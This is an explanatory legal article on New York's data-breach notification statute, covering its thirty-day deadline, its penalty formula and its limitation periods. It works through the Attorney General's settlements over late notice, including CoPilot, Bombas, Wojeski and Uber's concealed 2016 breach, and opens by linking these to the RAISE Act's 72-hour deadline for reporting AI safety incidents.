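# Late Breach Notices in New York and the Deadlines for Reporting AI Safety Incidents

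## What does New York require after a data breach, and what can a late notice cost?

A data breach happens when someone without permission accesses or copies personal information held by an organisation. The intruder may be a hacker or an employee with no business reason to look, and the information may be anything from passwords to patient files. The people affected usually can't find out on their own. Someone who learns that a stranger has her Social Security number can freeze her credit and watch her bank statements, but each week that she doesn't know gives a thief more time to open accounts in her name. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet, because a notice brings bad press and often a lawsuit, so state legislatures made notice compulsory. All fifty states have at least one breach-notification law, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *New York Enacts Immediate Updates to Breach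 Notification Law* (2025), and New York has had one since 2005.

New York's breach notification law is section 899-aa of the General Business Law. The Attorney General enforces it against businesses of every kind, through lawsuits or settlements. The law firm Constangy's *Data Breach Notification Statute* explains that the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) regulates firms that need a licence or similar permission under the state's Banking, Insurance or Financial Services Law. DFS has its own cybersecurity rules for those firms. An insurer that loses customer data can therefore have to answer to both offices, while a retailer deals only with the Attorney General.

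From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) will require developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS). The Attorney General, who also enforces the state's breach notice law, will enforce that deadline. No one can have been penalized for missing it yet, so the state's handling of late breach notices is the nearest thing to a precedent.

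### Which data and which events count

Section 899-aa covers only what the legislature calls "private information", and the current text, in the New York State Senate's *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025), defines this in two ways. One is information that identifies a person, combined with a sensitive item:

- a Social Security number
- a driver's licence or state identity card number
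- a financial account or card number, together with the code that unlocks it, or alone if a thief could use it without one
- biometric data such as a fingerprint or iris image
- medical information
- health insurance information

The law also covers a username or email address together with the password or security answer that opens the account, even without a name. Notice is not required for a stolen list of names and home addresses, or for a stolen file of encrypted Social Security numbers unless the thief also got the key.

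The two health items joined the list on 21 March 2025. In *New Year, New Data Breach Notification Requirements in New York* (2025), the law firm Ropes & Gray expects them to matter most for businesses outside the federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, such as life-sciences and consumer health companies. Previously, these companies could lose a customer's medical history without having to tell her, as long as nothing else on the list was lost with it.

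A breach is unauthorised access to such data, or acquisition of it, that compromises its security, confidentiality or integrity. Before 2019, a company could argue that there was no breach because an intruder had only viewed the data and not taken it. The SHIELD Act of that year (Stop Hacks and Improve Electronic Data Security) ended that argument by adding access to the definition, as the New York Law Journal article *Data Breach Liability* (2026) explains. The Act also dropped a condition that the company do business in New York, so a Texas firm that holds one New Yorker's Social Security number now has duties under section 899-aa. An employee who opens a file in good faith for the company's own purposes does not cause a breach, as long as nobody then misuses or leaks its contents.

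### When the thirty days start, and who must hear

A business that owns or licenses the data must notify affected New York residents "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", and no later than thirty days after the breach is discovered. The Attorney General could still call a delay unreasonable within those thirty days, for example if a company knew everything it needed on day three but didn't mail its letters until day twenty-nine.

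The trigger for a reporting deadline is the event or state of knowledge that starts it. Here the trigger is discovery, which the legislature did not define. Suppose an alarm goes off on a Monday, an analyst sees an intruder inside the customer database that Thursday, and three weeks later an outside forensic firm confirms which files the intruder copied. Thursday looks like the best starting date. The alarm alone is probably too early, since a breach by definition involves private information and nobody knew on Monday that any was at risk. The company would prefer to count from the forensic report, but the wording suggests an earlier date because the duty extends to residents whose data the company "reasonably believed" an intruder had reached, which doesn't require proof. Choosing Thursday is still an inference from the text, and a company with good lawyers would contest it.

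A company that holds data for others, such as a payroll processor, must notify the data's owner immediately, and at the latest thirty days after discovery. The owner must then notify the residents. The thirty-day limit runs from the discovery of the breach, but the law doesn't specify whose discovery counts, so it is unclear whether the owner gets thirty days of its own. If the processor's discovery counts, an owner who hears on day twenty-nine has one day to notify the residents. If each business has its own period, which is the more natural reading, a resident could wait nearly sixty days without either business exceeding the thirty-day limit.

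A company can notify people by letter, by telephone if it keeps a log of the calls, or electronically if they have agreed to that. The notice must list the kinds of information the intruder reached, the company's contact details, and the government agencies that advise on identity theft. The company can instead use email, a website posting and the news media if it shows the Attorney General that direct notice would cost more than $250,000 or would have to reach more than 500,000 people, or if it lacks the addresses.

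If even one resident is due a notice, the company must also inform the Attorney General, the Department of State and the State Police, all of whom receive the report through one portal on the Attorney General's site, as Ropes & Gray notes. DFS must hear too if the company is one that it regulates. Where more than 5,000 residents are due notices at one time, so must the consumer reporting agencies, the firms that compile credit histories. Oddly, the legislature set no number of days for the report to the Attorney General. It has to include a template of the letter to residents and must not hold that letter up, so in practice the two tend to go out together. (The report to DFS is another matter, with a 72-hour deadline under the department's own rules.)

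### Lawful reasons to wait, or to say nothing

A company may delay notice if a law enforcement agency determines that notice would impede a criminal investigation. This exception does not protect a company that calls the FBI and then delays notice because it assumes the FBI would prefer silence. Once the agency drops its objection, the company must send the notices.

There is also an exception for inadvertent disclosures by people who had permission to see the data, such as a clerk who emails a spreadsheet to the wrong colleague. It applies if the company reasonably determines that misuse or financial harm is unlikely. For online credentials that end up with unknown recipients, the company must consider emotional harm as well. It must put the determination in writing and keep it for at least five years, which leaves a dated record of when the company knew about the exposure and why it decided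 not to give notice. If the incident affects more than 500 New York residents, the company must send the Attorney General a copy within ten days after the determination. The exception doesn't cover hacks, because a hacker never had permission to see the data.

The last exception covers companies that already notify people under another regime, such as HIPAA, the federal rules for financial institutions or the DFS cybersecurity rules. Section 899-aa does not require them to send the same people a second notice, but they must still notify the state agencies. Lawyers disagree about whether companies covered by HIPAA still have the sixty days it allows. Ropes & Gray reads the exception as preserving the sixty days for HIPAA breaches, whereas the legal blog Byte Back tells HIPAA-regulated businesses that they now have thirty. The text fits Ropes & Gray's reading better, because it excuses any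 "additional notice" once a HIPAA notice has gone out. But a hospital that has notified nobody by day thirty-one has not yet sent the notice that the exception depends on, so a cautious hospital will notify people within thirty days.

### How "without unreasonable delay" became thirty days

For its first nineteen years, section 899-aa set no fixed number of days for giving notice. The 2005 wording required notice in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay, consistent with the needs of law enforcement or with "any measures necessary to determine the scope of the breach" and restore the system. LegiScan's *NY S05575* (2019), which reproduces the text of the SHIELD Act with the old words in brackets, shows that the Act left this standard almost unchanged. The Act did raise the penalties, and its sponsors introduced it at the Attorney General's request.

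The law was generous in the time it allowed for determining a breach's scope. Forensic work on a large network can take months, and a company that took three months could say it had spent all of them on work the legislature permitted. To show otherwise, the Attorney General had to reconstruct the investigation and argue about which weeks were necessary.

Senator Comrie's bill to change this had versions in three earlier legislative sessions, the first in 2017–2018. The January 2023 version and its first revision both proposed a fifteen-day deadline, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S2659B* (2023). The final version set the deadline at thirty days. It became law on 21 December 2024 and took effect the same day. The official copy, the New York State Legislature's *Laws of New York, 2024, Chapter 647* (2024), shows that the law added the thirty-day limit and removed the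 allowance for determining the scope of the breach and restoring the system, leaving only the law-enforcement exception.

The deletion may be the more important of the two changes. If the legislature had added the thirty-day limit but kept the allowance, companies would have argued that they had thirty days plus however long the forensics took. Now a company still investigating on day thirty has to notify everyone it reasonably believes to be affected and correct any errors later. Time spent determining the scope of the breach can presumably still justify a delay within the thirty days, but under the amended text it can't justify a longer one. Companies now have room to argue about the date of discovery instead, so one that wants more time has a reason to describe its early findings as mere suspicion.

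The bill requires notice within thirty days of discovering a breach. The Senate's own summary is a little misleading because it counts the thirty days from the breach itself. An intruder can be in a network for a year before anyone notices, and the deadline doesn't start until someone does.

State agencies that lose data remain under the old flexible standard, as Byte Back points out, so the amendment's thirty-day deadline applies only to private businesses. Read literally, the December text also required every company in the state to report its breaches to DFS, including companies that DFS does not regulate. The legislature corrected this with a further amendment on 14 February 2025. Breaches discovered by companies before 21 December 2024 presumably stay under the older wording, so the Attorney General's cases over those breaches depend on whether a delay was reasonable, not on the number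 of days.

### What the court can order

Only the Attorney General can sue under Section 899-aa. A court can issue an injunction to stop the violation, and it can award damages for the actual costs or losses, including consequential financial losses, of people who were entitled to notice and did not get it. If the company violated the law "knowingly or recklessly", the court can also impose a civil penalty.

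The penalty is the greater of two amounts: $5,000, or "up to twenty dollars per instance of failed notification", where the second amount cannot exceed $250,000. FindLaw (2026) has the same wording in a copy current as of 1 January 2026. If *n* is the number of failed notifications and the court uses the full $20, the highest penalty is

max($5,000, min($20 × *n*, $250,000)).

| New York residents without notice | $20 × residents | Highest penalty | Penalty per resident |
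|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $50.00 |
| 5,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $20.00 |
| 12,500 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $20.00 |
| 1,000,000 | $20,000,000 | $250,000 | $0.25 |

For 100 residents, $20 each comes to only $2,000, so the $5,000 floor applies, as it does for anything up to 250 residents. For 5,000 residents, the maximum is $100,000. The penalty reaches the $250,000 cap at 12,500 residents, so a company that knowingly fails to notify a million New Yorkers faces the same maximum under this section as one that knowingly fails to notify 12,500. These amounts are ceilings, since the court "may" impose the penalty and may choose less than $20 per resident.

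The SHIELD Act set the present figures by doubling the rate from $10 and raising the cap from $150,000. Because the rate rose proportionally more than the cap, the penalty now reaches the cap at fewer than the 15,000 residents it took before.

For a large company, $250,000 is not much money. When the legislature wrote the rule on substitute notice, it assumed that notifying people directly could cost more than that. Delay only postpones the cost of the letters, so comparing the two amounts is fairer for a company that never intends to send them.

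The penalty also requires a knowing or reckless violation, so carelessness isn't enough. Suppose a company misses the deadline because two departments each thought the other was writing the letters. The company has broken the law, and the Attorney General can get an injunction, but the penalty depends on showing that somebody knew of the duty or consciously risked missing it. Evidence of that would be in the company's own emails and incident logs. The section doesn't define "knowingly" or "recklessly", so this reading uses their ordinary legal meanings.

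### Is a late notice a "failed notification"?

The formula multiplies by the number of instances of failed notification, a term the legislature also left undefined. A company that told nobody has clearly failed to notify, but it is unclear whether the same is true of a company that told everybody ninety days after discovering the breach.

The company can argue that a late notification is not a failed one, because the customer still received the letter. Courts also tend to read penalty provisions narrowly when the wording is ambiguous, and the legislature could easily have written "failed or late". The Attorney General would reply that section 899-aa calls for notification within thirty days, so a company that sends nothing in that time has failed to give the required notification, even if it sends letters later. Also, if any late letter cured the failure, a company could wait until it heard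 that the Attorney General was asking questions, then send all its letters and reduce its count of failed notifications to zero.

Even on the company's reading, a knowing or reckless delay is still a violation, so the $5,000 minimum applies. For a breach affecting 12,500 or more residents, the two readings can therefore differ by up to $245,000 in penalties. The damages clause is similarly ambiguous. It covers people to whom the company did not provide notification "pursuant to this article". If a thief emptied a customer's account on day sixty and she got her letter on day ninety, she could argue that a notice sent after the deadline was not pursuant to the article. That wording gives her a somewhat stronger textual argument for damages than the Attorney General has for penalties.

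The Attorney General's lawsuits have not settled the question. The state sued the doughnut chain Dunkin' under section 899-aa for failing to notify customers, and also claimed that the notice the company sent after a 2018 attack was incomplete and misleading, according to National Law Review. The case ended in a consent order in September 2020, so no judge had to define a failed notification. A March 2025 suit against National General and its later owner Allstate also alleges that the insurer never told people about a first breach, according to Hunton's *New York Attorney General Sues Insurance Companies Over Multiple Data Breaches*. *New York State (Court) Of Mind* (Maatman, Garippo and Underwood, 2025) describes only one ruling in that suit, a federal judge's decision on 28 October 2025 to send it back to state court. Because both suits allege that people were never notified, the failures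 are easy to count.

The wider reading seems better, because under the narrower one there is almost no penalty for missing the thirty-day limit. But a company would have a respectable argument against the wider reading, and the Attorney General has to allow for that in any negotiation.

### How long the Attorney General has to sue

The Attorney General has three years to bring a case under section 899-aa, counted from the day the office became aware of the violation or the day the company sent its notice to the state, whichever came first. No case can be brought more than six years after the company discovered the breach, "unless the company took steps to hide the breach".

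A company that discovers a breach on 1 March 2025 must send its notification letters by 31 March. Suppose it sends them, along with its report to the state, on 1 September, five months late. If the Attorney General had not heard about the breach before then, the office has until 1 September 2028 to sue.

Now suppose the company never reports the breach and the Attorney General learns of it from a former employee in February 2031. The three-year limit would run until February 2034, but the six-year limit expires on 1 March 2031, so the Attorney General has a few weeks to prepare and file a case. If the company took steps to hide the breach, the six-year limit does not apply and the Attorney General has the full three years.

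These rules give a company that is already late some reason to report anyway, since reporting starts a three-year limit on bringing a case. They also discourage concealing a breach, because concealment can leave the company open to a case indefinitely. Before 2019, the law had no six-year limit or concealment clause, and a case had to be brought within two years of the act or its discovery.

Silence alone probably doesn't count as a step to hide the breach. The phrase suggests an action, such as deleting logs or giving investigators a false account. Also, the three-year limit already protects a company that has reported to the state, so the six-year limit mainly benefits companies that never reported. If silence alone removed the six-year limit, it would protect hardly anyone.

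### Routes past the cap

The $250,000 cap applies only to the penalty under section 899-aa. That section preserves any other remedies the law allows, and the Attorney General has several.

The broadest statute is section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which lets the Attorney General sue over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. Justia's *General Duties* (2025) sets out its wide definitions. "Fraud" includes concealment and suppression, and conduct is "repeated" if it affects more than one person, so one decision to withhold a notice from two customers may be enough. The court can order restitution and damages without a cap.

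Section 349 of the General Business Law forbids deceptive business practices, and for these the penalty is up to $5,000 for each violation, under New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023). Fifty violations already reach $250,000. If a court treated every misled customer as a separate violation the theoretical total for a large breach would run into the billions, though the penalty clause does not define the unit and nobody should expect a court to go that far. The clause also lacks the words "knowingly or recklessly". (Constangy's summary gives a figure of $15,000 per violation, but the legislature kept that for abnormal disruptions of the market, such as a declared emergency.)

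A law against deception does not easily cover late notice alone, since the company may have said nothing false. The Attorney General has had two ways to bring a case anyway. One is to point to a misleading statement the company made about its security or the breach. The other is to use section 899-bb, which the SHIELD Act added and which requires companies to keep reasonable safeguards for private information. Failing to do so counts as a violation of section 349 and carries the same penalties, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 899-BB* shows. Companies that notify late have often had weak security as well. Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026) lists delayed notification alongside missing encryption and weak authentication in its description of the office's 2025 data-security cases.

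In 2025 the legislature created a third way to challenge a late notice when it passed the FAIR Business Practices Act, which extended section 349 to unfair and abusive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Unfairness fits a late notice much better than deception does, because people who haven't heard of a breach can't protect themselves from it. It is unclear how far the courts will accept that argument.

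The Attorney General uses most of this leverage in negotiation. Instead of suing, the office may accept an assurance of discontinuance, a written settlement in which the company agrees to terms without a court judgment. The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the vision-insurance company EyeMed is typical in form, combining the office's findings with the relief that both sides accepted. The office opened that investigation under sections 63(12), 349 and 899-bb. If the company later breaks the assurance, evidence of that is prima facie proof that it violated the underlying law, so the violation is treated as established in the next case unless the company can rebut it.

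## How has the Attorney General treated companies that gave notice late?

Besides the Uber case, the New York Attorney General announced at least four settlements between 2016 and 2025 that faulted a company for telling people about a breach late or never telling them. The companies paid between $60,000 and $130,000. The shortest delay was about five months, at a firm that had also kept quiet about an earlier breach for more than fifteen months.

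The table below adds two cases for comparison. OrthopedicsNY, a medical practice, took ten months to notify its patients, but reports of its settlement mention only weak security. The state sued National General, an insurer, in 2025. The National General row covers the first of the company's two breaches.

| Company | Discovered the breach | Notified people | New Yorkers affected | Paid | Weak security among the charges? |
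|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZcontactsUSA (settled 2016) | June 2015 | Never | Some of 25,000+ cardholders nationwide | $100,000 | Yes |
| CoPilot (settled 2017) | By January 2016 | 18 January 2017 | 25,561 | $130,000 | No |
| Bombas (settled 2019) | November 2014 | March or May 2018 | 2,971 | $65,000 | No |
| Wojeski (settled 2025) | 28 July 2023; second breach 31 May 2024 | November 2024 | More than 4,700 | $60,000 | Yes |
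| OrthopedicsNY (settled 2025) | Attack 28 December 2023; data theft confirmed 5 September 2024 | 30 October 2024 | Most or all of 656,086 people | $500,000 | Yes, and no reported charge over timing |
| National General (sued 2025) | Autumn 2020 | April 2021, by its new owner | More than 9,100 | Nothing yet reported | Yes |

### CoPilot and the FBI

CoPilot Provider Support Services ran a website that doctors used to check whether a patient's insurance would pay for certain drugs. On 26 October 2015 an intruder got in through the site's administration page and downloaded records on 221,178 patients, 25,561 of them in New York. The records included Social Security numbers for 11,372 of the New Yorkers. These figures come from the Attorney General's announcement, which Dissent (2017) reprinted in *NYS settles with CoPilot Provider Services over delayed breach notification*.

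CoPilot suspected a former employee and asked the FBI to investigate. The FBI began its investigation in mid-February 2016. The first formal notices to New York patients went out on 18 January 2017. CoPilot blamed the delay on the investigation.

The Attorney General did not accept this. The FBI had never determined that notifying patients would compromise its investigation, and it had never told CoPilot to wait. Section 899-aa leaves that judgment to the law enforcement agency, so CoPilot could not make it on the FBI's behalf.

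The Attorney General also found that CoPilot gave notice more than a year after learning of the breach. The company must therefore have known by 18 January 2016, about four weeks before the FBI opened its investigation. Even a valid request from the FBI could not have explained those four weeks of delay.

CoPilot's worry may have been sincere, since a letter to more than 200,000 patients could easily have warned the suspect. But the company had eleven months to ask the FBI whether it wanted the letters held back. If an open investigation were enough by itself to justify a delay, any company could get an indefinite extension by reporting its own breach to the police.

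New York's statute doesn't specify what form the agency's request must take. AGG's *NY AG Fines Healthcare Firm $130,000 for Improperly Delaying Breach Notices* contrasts this with the more precise federal health-privacy rules under HIPAA. Under those rules, a written request justifies a delay for the period it specifies. If an official makes the request orally, the company has to document it, including who made it, and can wait no more than thirty days unless a written request follows.

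The settlement put CoPilot under a stricter rule than the statute. CoPilot may now delay notice only if an authorised official investigating the incident for criminal prosecution directs it to in writing. It must then ask for a date when it can notify people, and if the official won't give one, it must stay in contact until the official approves the notice. These terms bind only CoPilot. Another company could still rely on a phone call from a detective, but it would have to prove what the detective said. The CoPilot terms are a fair guide to the evidence the Attorney General would want.

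According to Dissent, CoPilot also disputed that HIPAA applied to it. Dissent had asked the company months earlier why notice took so long and got no answer. AGG thinks CoPilot may have been a "business associate", a contractor that handles patient data for a healthcare provider. The Attorney General didn't need to settle whether HIPAA applied, because section 899-aa applied either way. CoPilot paid $130,000 and agreed to train every officer, manager and employee in their part in giving timely notice.

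### Bombas and the penalty formula

Bombas sells socks online. In September 2014 hackers planted code in its shop software to steal card details, and they reached the data of 39,561 customers. Troutman Sanders' *Sock Maker Bombas Settles With New York AG Over Failure to Notify* (2019) reports that the company found the code in November, did not start fixing the problem until January 2015, put the code back by mistake, and deleted it permanently on 8 February. It told the payment card companies and concluded that the breach needed no further investigation.

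Bombas did not notify customers for more than three years. Troutman Sanders dates the first notices to March 2018, while Mondaq's *Online Retailer Settles New York State Investigation Over Consumer Data Breach* says the company notified the 2,971 New York customers in May. Both dates could be right if Bombas sent its letters in batches.

Kelley Drye's *Sock Retailer Bombas Agrees to Pay $65,000 to NY over Data Breach* describes the allegations as a failure to comply with the breach notification statute. With no reported security charge to muddy the price, the case is a good test of the penalty formula. All of the delay came before the SHIELD Act of 2019 doubled the rate, so the old figure of $10 per failed notification applies:

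2,971 × $10 = $29,710

Bombas paid $65,000, more than twice that. If a late letter doesn't count as a failed notification, a court could have imposed at most $5,000 under section 899-aa, one-thirteenth of what Bombas paid.

A company can agree to pay more than a court could impose under one section, and Bombas had reasons to do so. The Attorney General could have added claims of deceptive practices under section 349, which allows up to $5,000 per violation, and eight violations at the maximum would have covered the gap. Defending a lawsuit might also have cost more than $65,000. Since either reason could explain the amount, the payment is weak evidence that the two sides treated late letters as failed notifications.

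The formula doesn't predict the other settlements well either. For CoPilot, the maximum penalty depends on which patients count. Medical and insurance details did not count as private information before March 2025, so strictly the law required notice only to the 11,372 New Yorkers whose Social Security numbers were taken. That gives a maximum of $113,720. If all 25,561 counted, the total would be $255,610, which the old cap would cut to $150,000. CoPilot paid $130,000, which is between the two maximums. The accounting firm Wojeski paid $60,000, although the current rate of $20 would have allowed about $94,000 for late notice alone and the Attorney General had also faulted its security.

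### Late notice alongside weak security

An intruder got into the website of EZcontactsUSA, an online retailer in Brooklyn, in August 2014. On 5 June 2015 the company's bank warned it that fraudulent charges were appearing on customers' cards. The company hired forensic investigators, who removed the malware, but it never told its customers about the breach, according to the Attorney General's announcement, *NY Announces $100K Settlement With E-Retailer After Data Breach* (2016).

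The retailer had advertised its site as "100% safe and secure", but it had no written security policy and no anti-virus software. It also kept no firewall logs, so investigators couldn't work out how often the attackers had visited. The Attorney General therefore charged it with misrepresenting its security as well as with failing to give notice. The $100,000 penalty covered both charges, and nobody outside the negotiation can tell how much of it was for failing to give notice.

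Wojeski & Co., an accounting firm in Albany, had two breaches to report. On 28 July 2023, its staff found that ransomware had locked them out of some files. The firm hired outside firms to investigate, and on 31 May 2024 it learned that an employee of one of those firms had improperly opened client data and emailed it elsewhere. Accounting Today's *CPA firm settles with NY AG over data breaches* reports that the first breach affected 5,881 people and the second affected 351. Finger Lakes Daily News reports that more than 4,700 New Yorkers had their data exposed.

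Wojeski told clients about both breaches in November 2024, at least fifteen months after the first and five months after the second. The thirty-day limit became law a few weeks later. If it had already applied, and had run from the day Wojeski learned of each incident, the firm's letters would have been due by 27 August 2023 and 30 June 2024. The settlement requires the firm to encrypt personal data, train its staff and keep an incident response plan that ensures timely notice.

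### Long waits that drew no reported charge

OrthopedicsNY, which runs clinics around Albany, suffered a ransomware attack on or around 28 December 2023. Its investigation took until 5 September 2024 to establish that the attackers had accessed personal data, and it began notifying patients on 30 October. The count of people affected rose from about 5,100 to 656,086. The practice paid $500,000, far more than any company in the table that settled over late notice.

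None of the published accounts mentions a charge over timing. The HIPAA Journal's *New York Attorney General Fines Capital Region Orthopedic Practice $500K* notes the ten-month wait but gives the violation as a failure to take reasonable security measures. National Law Review's *New York Attorney General Reaches $500,000 Settlement with Orthopedics Practice* (2026) lists the terms, which include encryption, monitoring and annual risk assessments, with nothing about faster notice. (Some summaries date the settlement to January 2026, but the Attorney General announced it on 26 December, according to *Orthopedic practice pays $500k fine over data breach* in Becker's.)

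The old allowance for determining a breach's scope may explain this, since OrthopedicsNY could say it spent eight months on that work. Its first letters went out fifty-five days after 5 September, the starting date most favorable to the practice, so a company with the same timeline would be late today.

The three large breach settlements of summer and autumn 2026 also seem to have been based on security failures. In October, a pediatric health network and its technology manager agreed to pay New York and Connecticut $2.7 million over a 2024 breach. The states claimed that the two had not taken "common" security measures, as Grande (2026) reported in *NY, Conn. Secure $2.7M Deal Over Health Network Data Breach*.

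In November the medical transcription company Perry Johnson & Associates (PJ&A) and four related companies settled over a 2023 breach that exposed the data of 4.2 million New Yorkers. PJ&A's software had recorded the intrusion, but nobody had set it up to send alerts, so PJ&A found out two months later, when the hackers contacted it. *Company that failed to protect medical data agrees to $300,000 penalty* (Ledda, 2026) mentions no charge of late notice.

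Those two months would not have counted as delay, because the deadline for notice starts at discovery. On its own, that rule would give companies a reason not to look for breaches, so the Attorney General treats poor monitoring as a security failing. The genetic-testing company 23andMe faced a similar charge after learning of its breach months after customers' data had become publicly available. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $18 Million From 23andMe* recounts that the company first denied the breach and then blamed its customers' passwords, but the failings it lists all concern security, including a lack of tools likely to detect a breach.

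### The two lawsuits

The Attorney General has sued under section 899-aa at least twice. The 2019 suit against Dunkin' ended in a consent order in 2020, before any judge had ruled on what the section means.

On 10 March 2025, the Attorney General sued National General and its later owner, Allstate. Between August and November 2020, bots collected driver's licence numbers from National General's online quote tool, and the company took more than two months to notice. The Attorney General alleges that it then told neither customers nor regulators, and didn't check whether its other systems had the same weakness. A separate quote tool for independent agents had it, and attackers used that tool to take the licence numbers of about 155,000 more New Yorkers before the company noticed in late January 2021. The combined total was more than 165,000, according to the Attorney General's announcement,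 which Dissent (2025) reposted in *Attorney General James Sues National General and Allstate Insurance*.

The suit accuses National General of failing to notify people of the first breach. But according to Hunton, Allstate began reporting that breach to regulators in February 2021, after it had bought the company, and notified New York residents in April. So the customers may have received a letter about five months late rather than none at all. A judge might then have to decide whether a late notice counts as a "failed notification". If so, the maximum penalty for the first breach is $182,000, or $20 for each of 9,100 New Yorkers, instead of $5,000.

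The only ruling so far sent the case back to state court, although the companies had argued that the state's claims depended on federal privacy laws. One disputed question, Maatman and colleagues explain, is whether a company that followed federal rules on breach notification is safe from liability under state law. The federal judge, Lewis Kaplan, thought the answer would depend too heavily on the facts to guide future cases, so he left it to the state court. Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Data Breach Fight With New York Returns to State Court* also covered the October 2025 return, which appears to be the latest reported step in the case.

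### What the size of the payment depends on

Companies that waited longer to give notice have not paid more. Bombas waited over three years and paid half as much as CoPilot, which waited between twelve and fifteen months. Wojeski's longest delay was about as long as CoPilot's, and it paid less than half as much, even though it also faced charges over its security.

The number of people affected matters a little. The next table compares the settlements for which the number of New Yorkers affected is known. Two of them, with the water filter seller Filters Fast and the vision insurer EyeMed, followed breaches in 2019 and 2020. Workplace Privacy Report's *New York Attorney General Letitia James* covers both.

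| Company | New Yorkers affected | Paid to New York | Per New Yorker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombas | 2,971 | $65,000 | $21.88 |
| Wojeski | 4,700 | $60,000 | $12.77 |
| Filters Fast | 17,000 | $200,000 | $11.76 |
| CoPilot | 25,561 | $130,000 | $5.09 |
| EyeMed | 99,000 | $600,000 | $6.06 |
| 23andMe | 305,245 | $705,000 | $2.31 |
| PJ&A | 4,200,000 | $100,000 | $0.02 |

The payment per affected New Yorker falls steeply as breaches get bigger. The largest breach here affected about 1,400 times as many New Yorkers as the smallest, but the largest payment is only about twelve times the smallest. PJ&A's two cents per person is a special case because the companies must pay the four states in the settlement a further $9.7 million if they don't meet its terms, according to *Medical data breach settlement requires reforms after 4.2 million New Yorkers affected* (2026).

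Massachusetts also pursued CoPilot over the same delay. CoPilot paid that state $120,000 for nearly 1,900 affected residents, or about $63 each, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Healthcare Services and IT Provider Resolves Data Breach* (2019). At New York's rate per person, it would have paid less than $10,000. The comparison is rough because the two states have different statutes, but it suggests that the penalty for a year's delay doesn't shrink much when fewer people are affected.

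Security failings seem to add more to a settlement than late notice does. Companies paid $65,000 and $130,000 in the cases where late notice was the only reported charge, while OrthopedicsNY and EyeMed, both security cases, paid $500,000 and $600,000. But the security cases also involved bigger breaches and probably richer companies, and there are too few settlements to tell how much each factor raised the amounts.

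The effect of concealment is even harder to isolate. EZcontactsUSA told nobody and paid $100,000, less than CoPilot paid after eventually notifying people. But EZcontactsUSA was a small retailer, and it also faced charges over its advertising and security.

### Why there are no cases about a few days

In these settlements, the Attorney General did not penalize any company for being only days or weeks late, but this does not show that the office tolerates short delays. The office announces the cases it wants other companies to notice, and it may have closed many smaller ones with a warning. Nobody has published a count of late notices that drew no penalty, so the odds of a penalty for any given delay are unknown.

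Settlements also leave the law untested. An assurance of discontinuance contains the Attorney General's findings, but no judge has weighed the evidence behind them. The office never had to prove in court that Bombas or CoPilot acted "knowingly or recklessly", as section 899-aa requires for a penalty. Bombas clearly knew about its breach, since it told the card companies, but it could have argued that it didn't know it had to notify its customers. Customers can't test the section in court either, since only the Attorney General can sue under it.

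The old standard is probably the main reason short delays are missing from the record. To bring a case over a six-week delay, the Attorney General had to argue about how the company had spent each week, while a case over a delay of a year or more was much easier to win. Now the Attorney General can prove a violation with only the dates of discovery and notice, which makes it practical to bring a case over a delay of a few weeks.

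No settlement described here applied the thirty-day limit of December 2024. The 2026 settlements all arose from breaches in 2023 or 2024, and their reported charges were about security. Cases over breaches that companies discovered in 2025 could easily still be under investigation, because these cases can take years. CoPilot settled five months after its first letters and Wojeski after about a year, but PJ&A settled three and a half years after it learned of its breach.

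## What did Uber hide, and what did the states make it do?

Before the breach that made it notorious, Uber had already paid New York a penalty for reporting an earlier one late. On 12 May 2014 a hacker got into a database with the names and driver's licence numbers of about 50,000 Uber drivers. Uber discovered this in September 2014 but did not tell the drivers or the Attorney General until 26 February 2015, more than five months later. The dates come from the Attorney General's 2018 announcement, which Dissent (2018) reprinted in *Uber settles with all 50 states and the District of Columbia*.

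Uber settled with the New York Attorney General in January 2016. The investigation had started over "God View", a tool that let Uber employees follow a rider's movements in real time, according to EPIC's *Uber, New York AG Reach Settlement Over Rider Data Privacy Practices* (2016). But the $20,000 penalty was for the late notice, according to TechCentral.ie's *Uber settles with New York AG for $20,000 over privacy lapse* (2016), Business Insurance, and the Attorney General's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx reposted that month.

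Uber's $20,000 payment is a third of the smallest payment in New York's other late-notice settlements. At the rate then in force, $10 per failed notification, it would cover 2,000 drivers. None of these accounts gives the number of New Yorkers among the 50,000 drivers, so the sum may reflect the formula or may be a round number both sides accepted. Uber also promised to obey section 899-aa and to require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password), or something similar, for access to certain personal data.

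### The second breach and the $100,000 "bounty"

The 2014 hacker had found a login key to Uber's cloud storage in code posted publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In October 2016 two hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account, found more such keys, and used them to download unencrypted files from the same storage. The court rulings in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describe both intrusions and are the source for most of what follows about events inside Uber.

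The hackers took the names, email addresses and phone numbers of 57 million riders and drivers, about 25 million of them in the United States. They also took about 600,000 driver's licence numbers, or 607,000 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber to pay $148 million in settlement over 2016 data breach*. The licence numbers were private information under section 899-aa, but names, email addresses and phone numbers alone are not. New York's law therefore required Uber to notify the drivers living in the state whose licence numbers were taken, but not the far larger number of riders.

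Uber learned of the breach on 14 November 2016, when one of the hackers emailed its chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan. Ten days earlier, Sullivan had given sworn testimony to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that was investigating Uber's security because of the 2014 breach. By 15 November he knew that an intruder had broken into Uber's accounts and might have obtained data. Under today's thirty-day limit, the letters to drivers would have been due around mid-December.

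The hackers wanted "six figures" to delete the data and keep quiet. Uber had a bug bounty programme, which paid outside researchers for reporting weaknesses in its systems. Craig Clark, a lawyer who reported to Sullivan, testified that Sullivan asked him, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" Uber paid the hackers $100,000, although the programme's usual maximum was $10,000.

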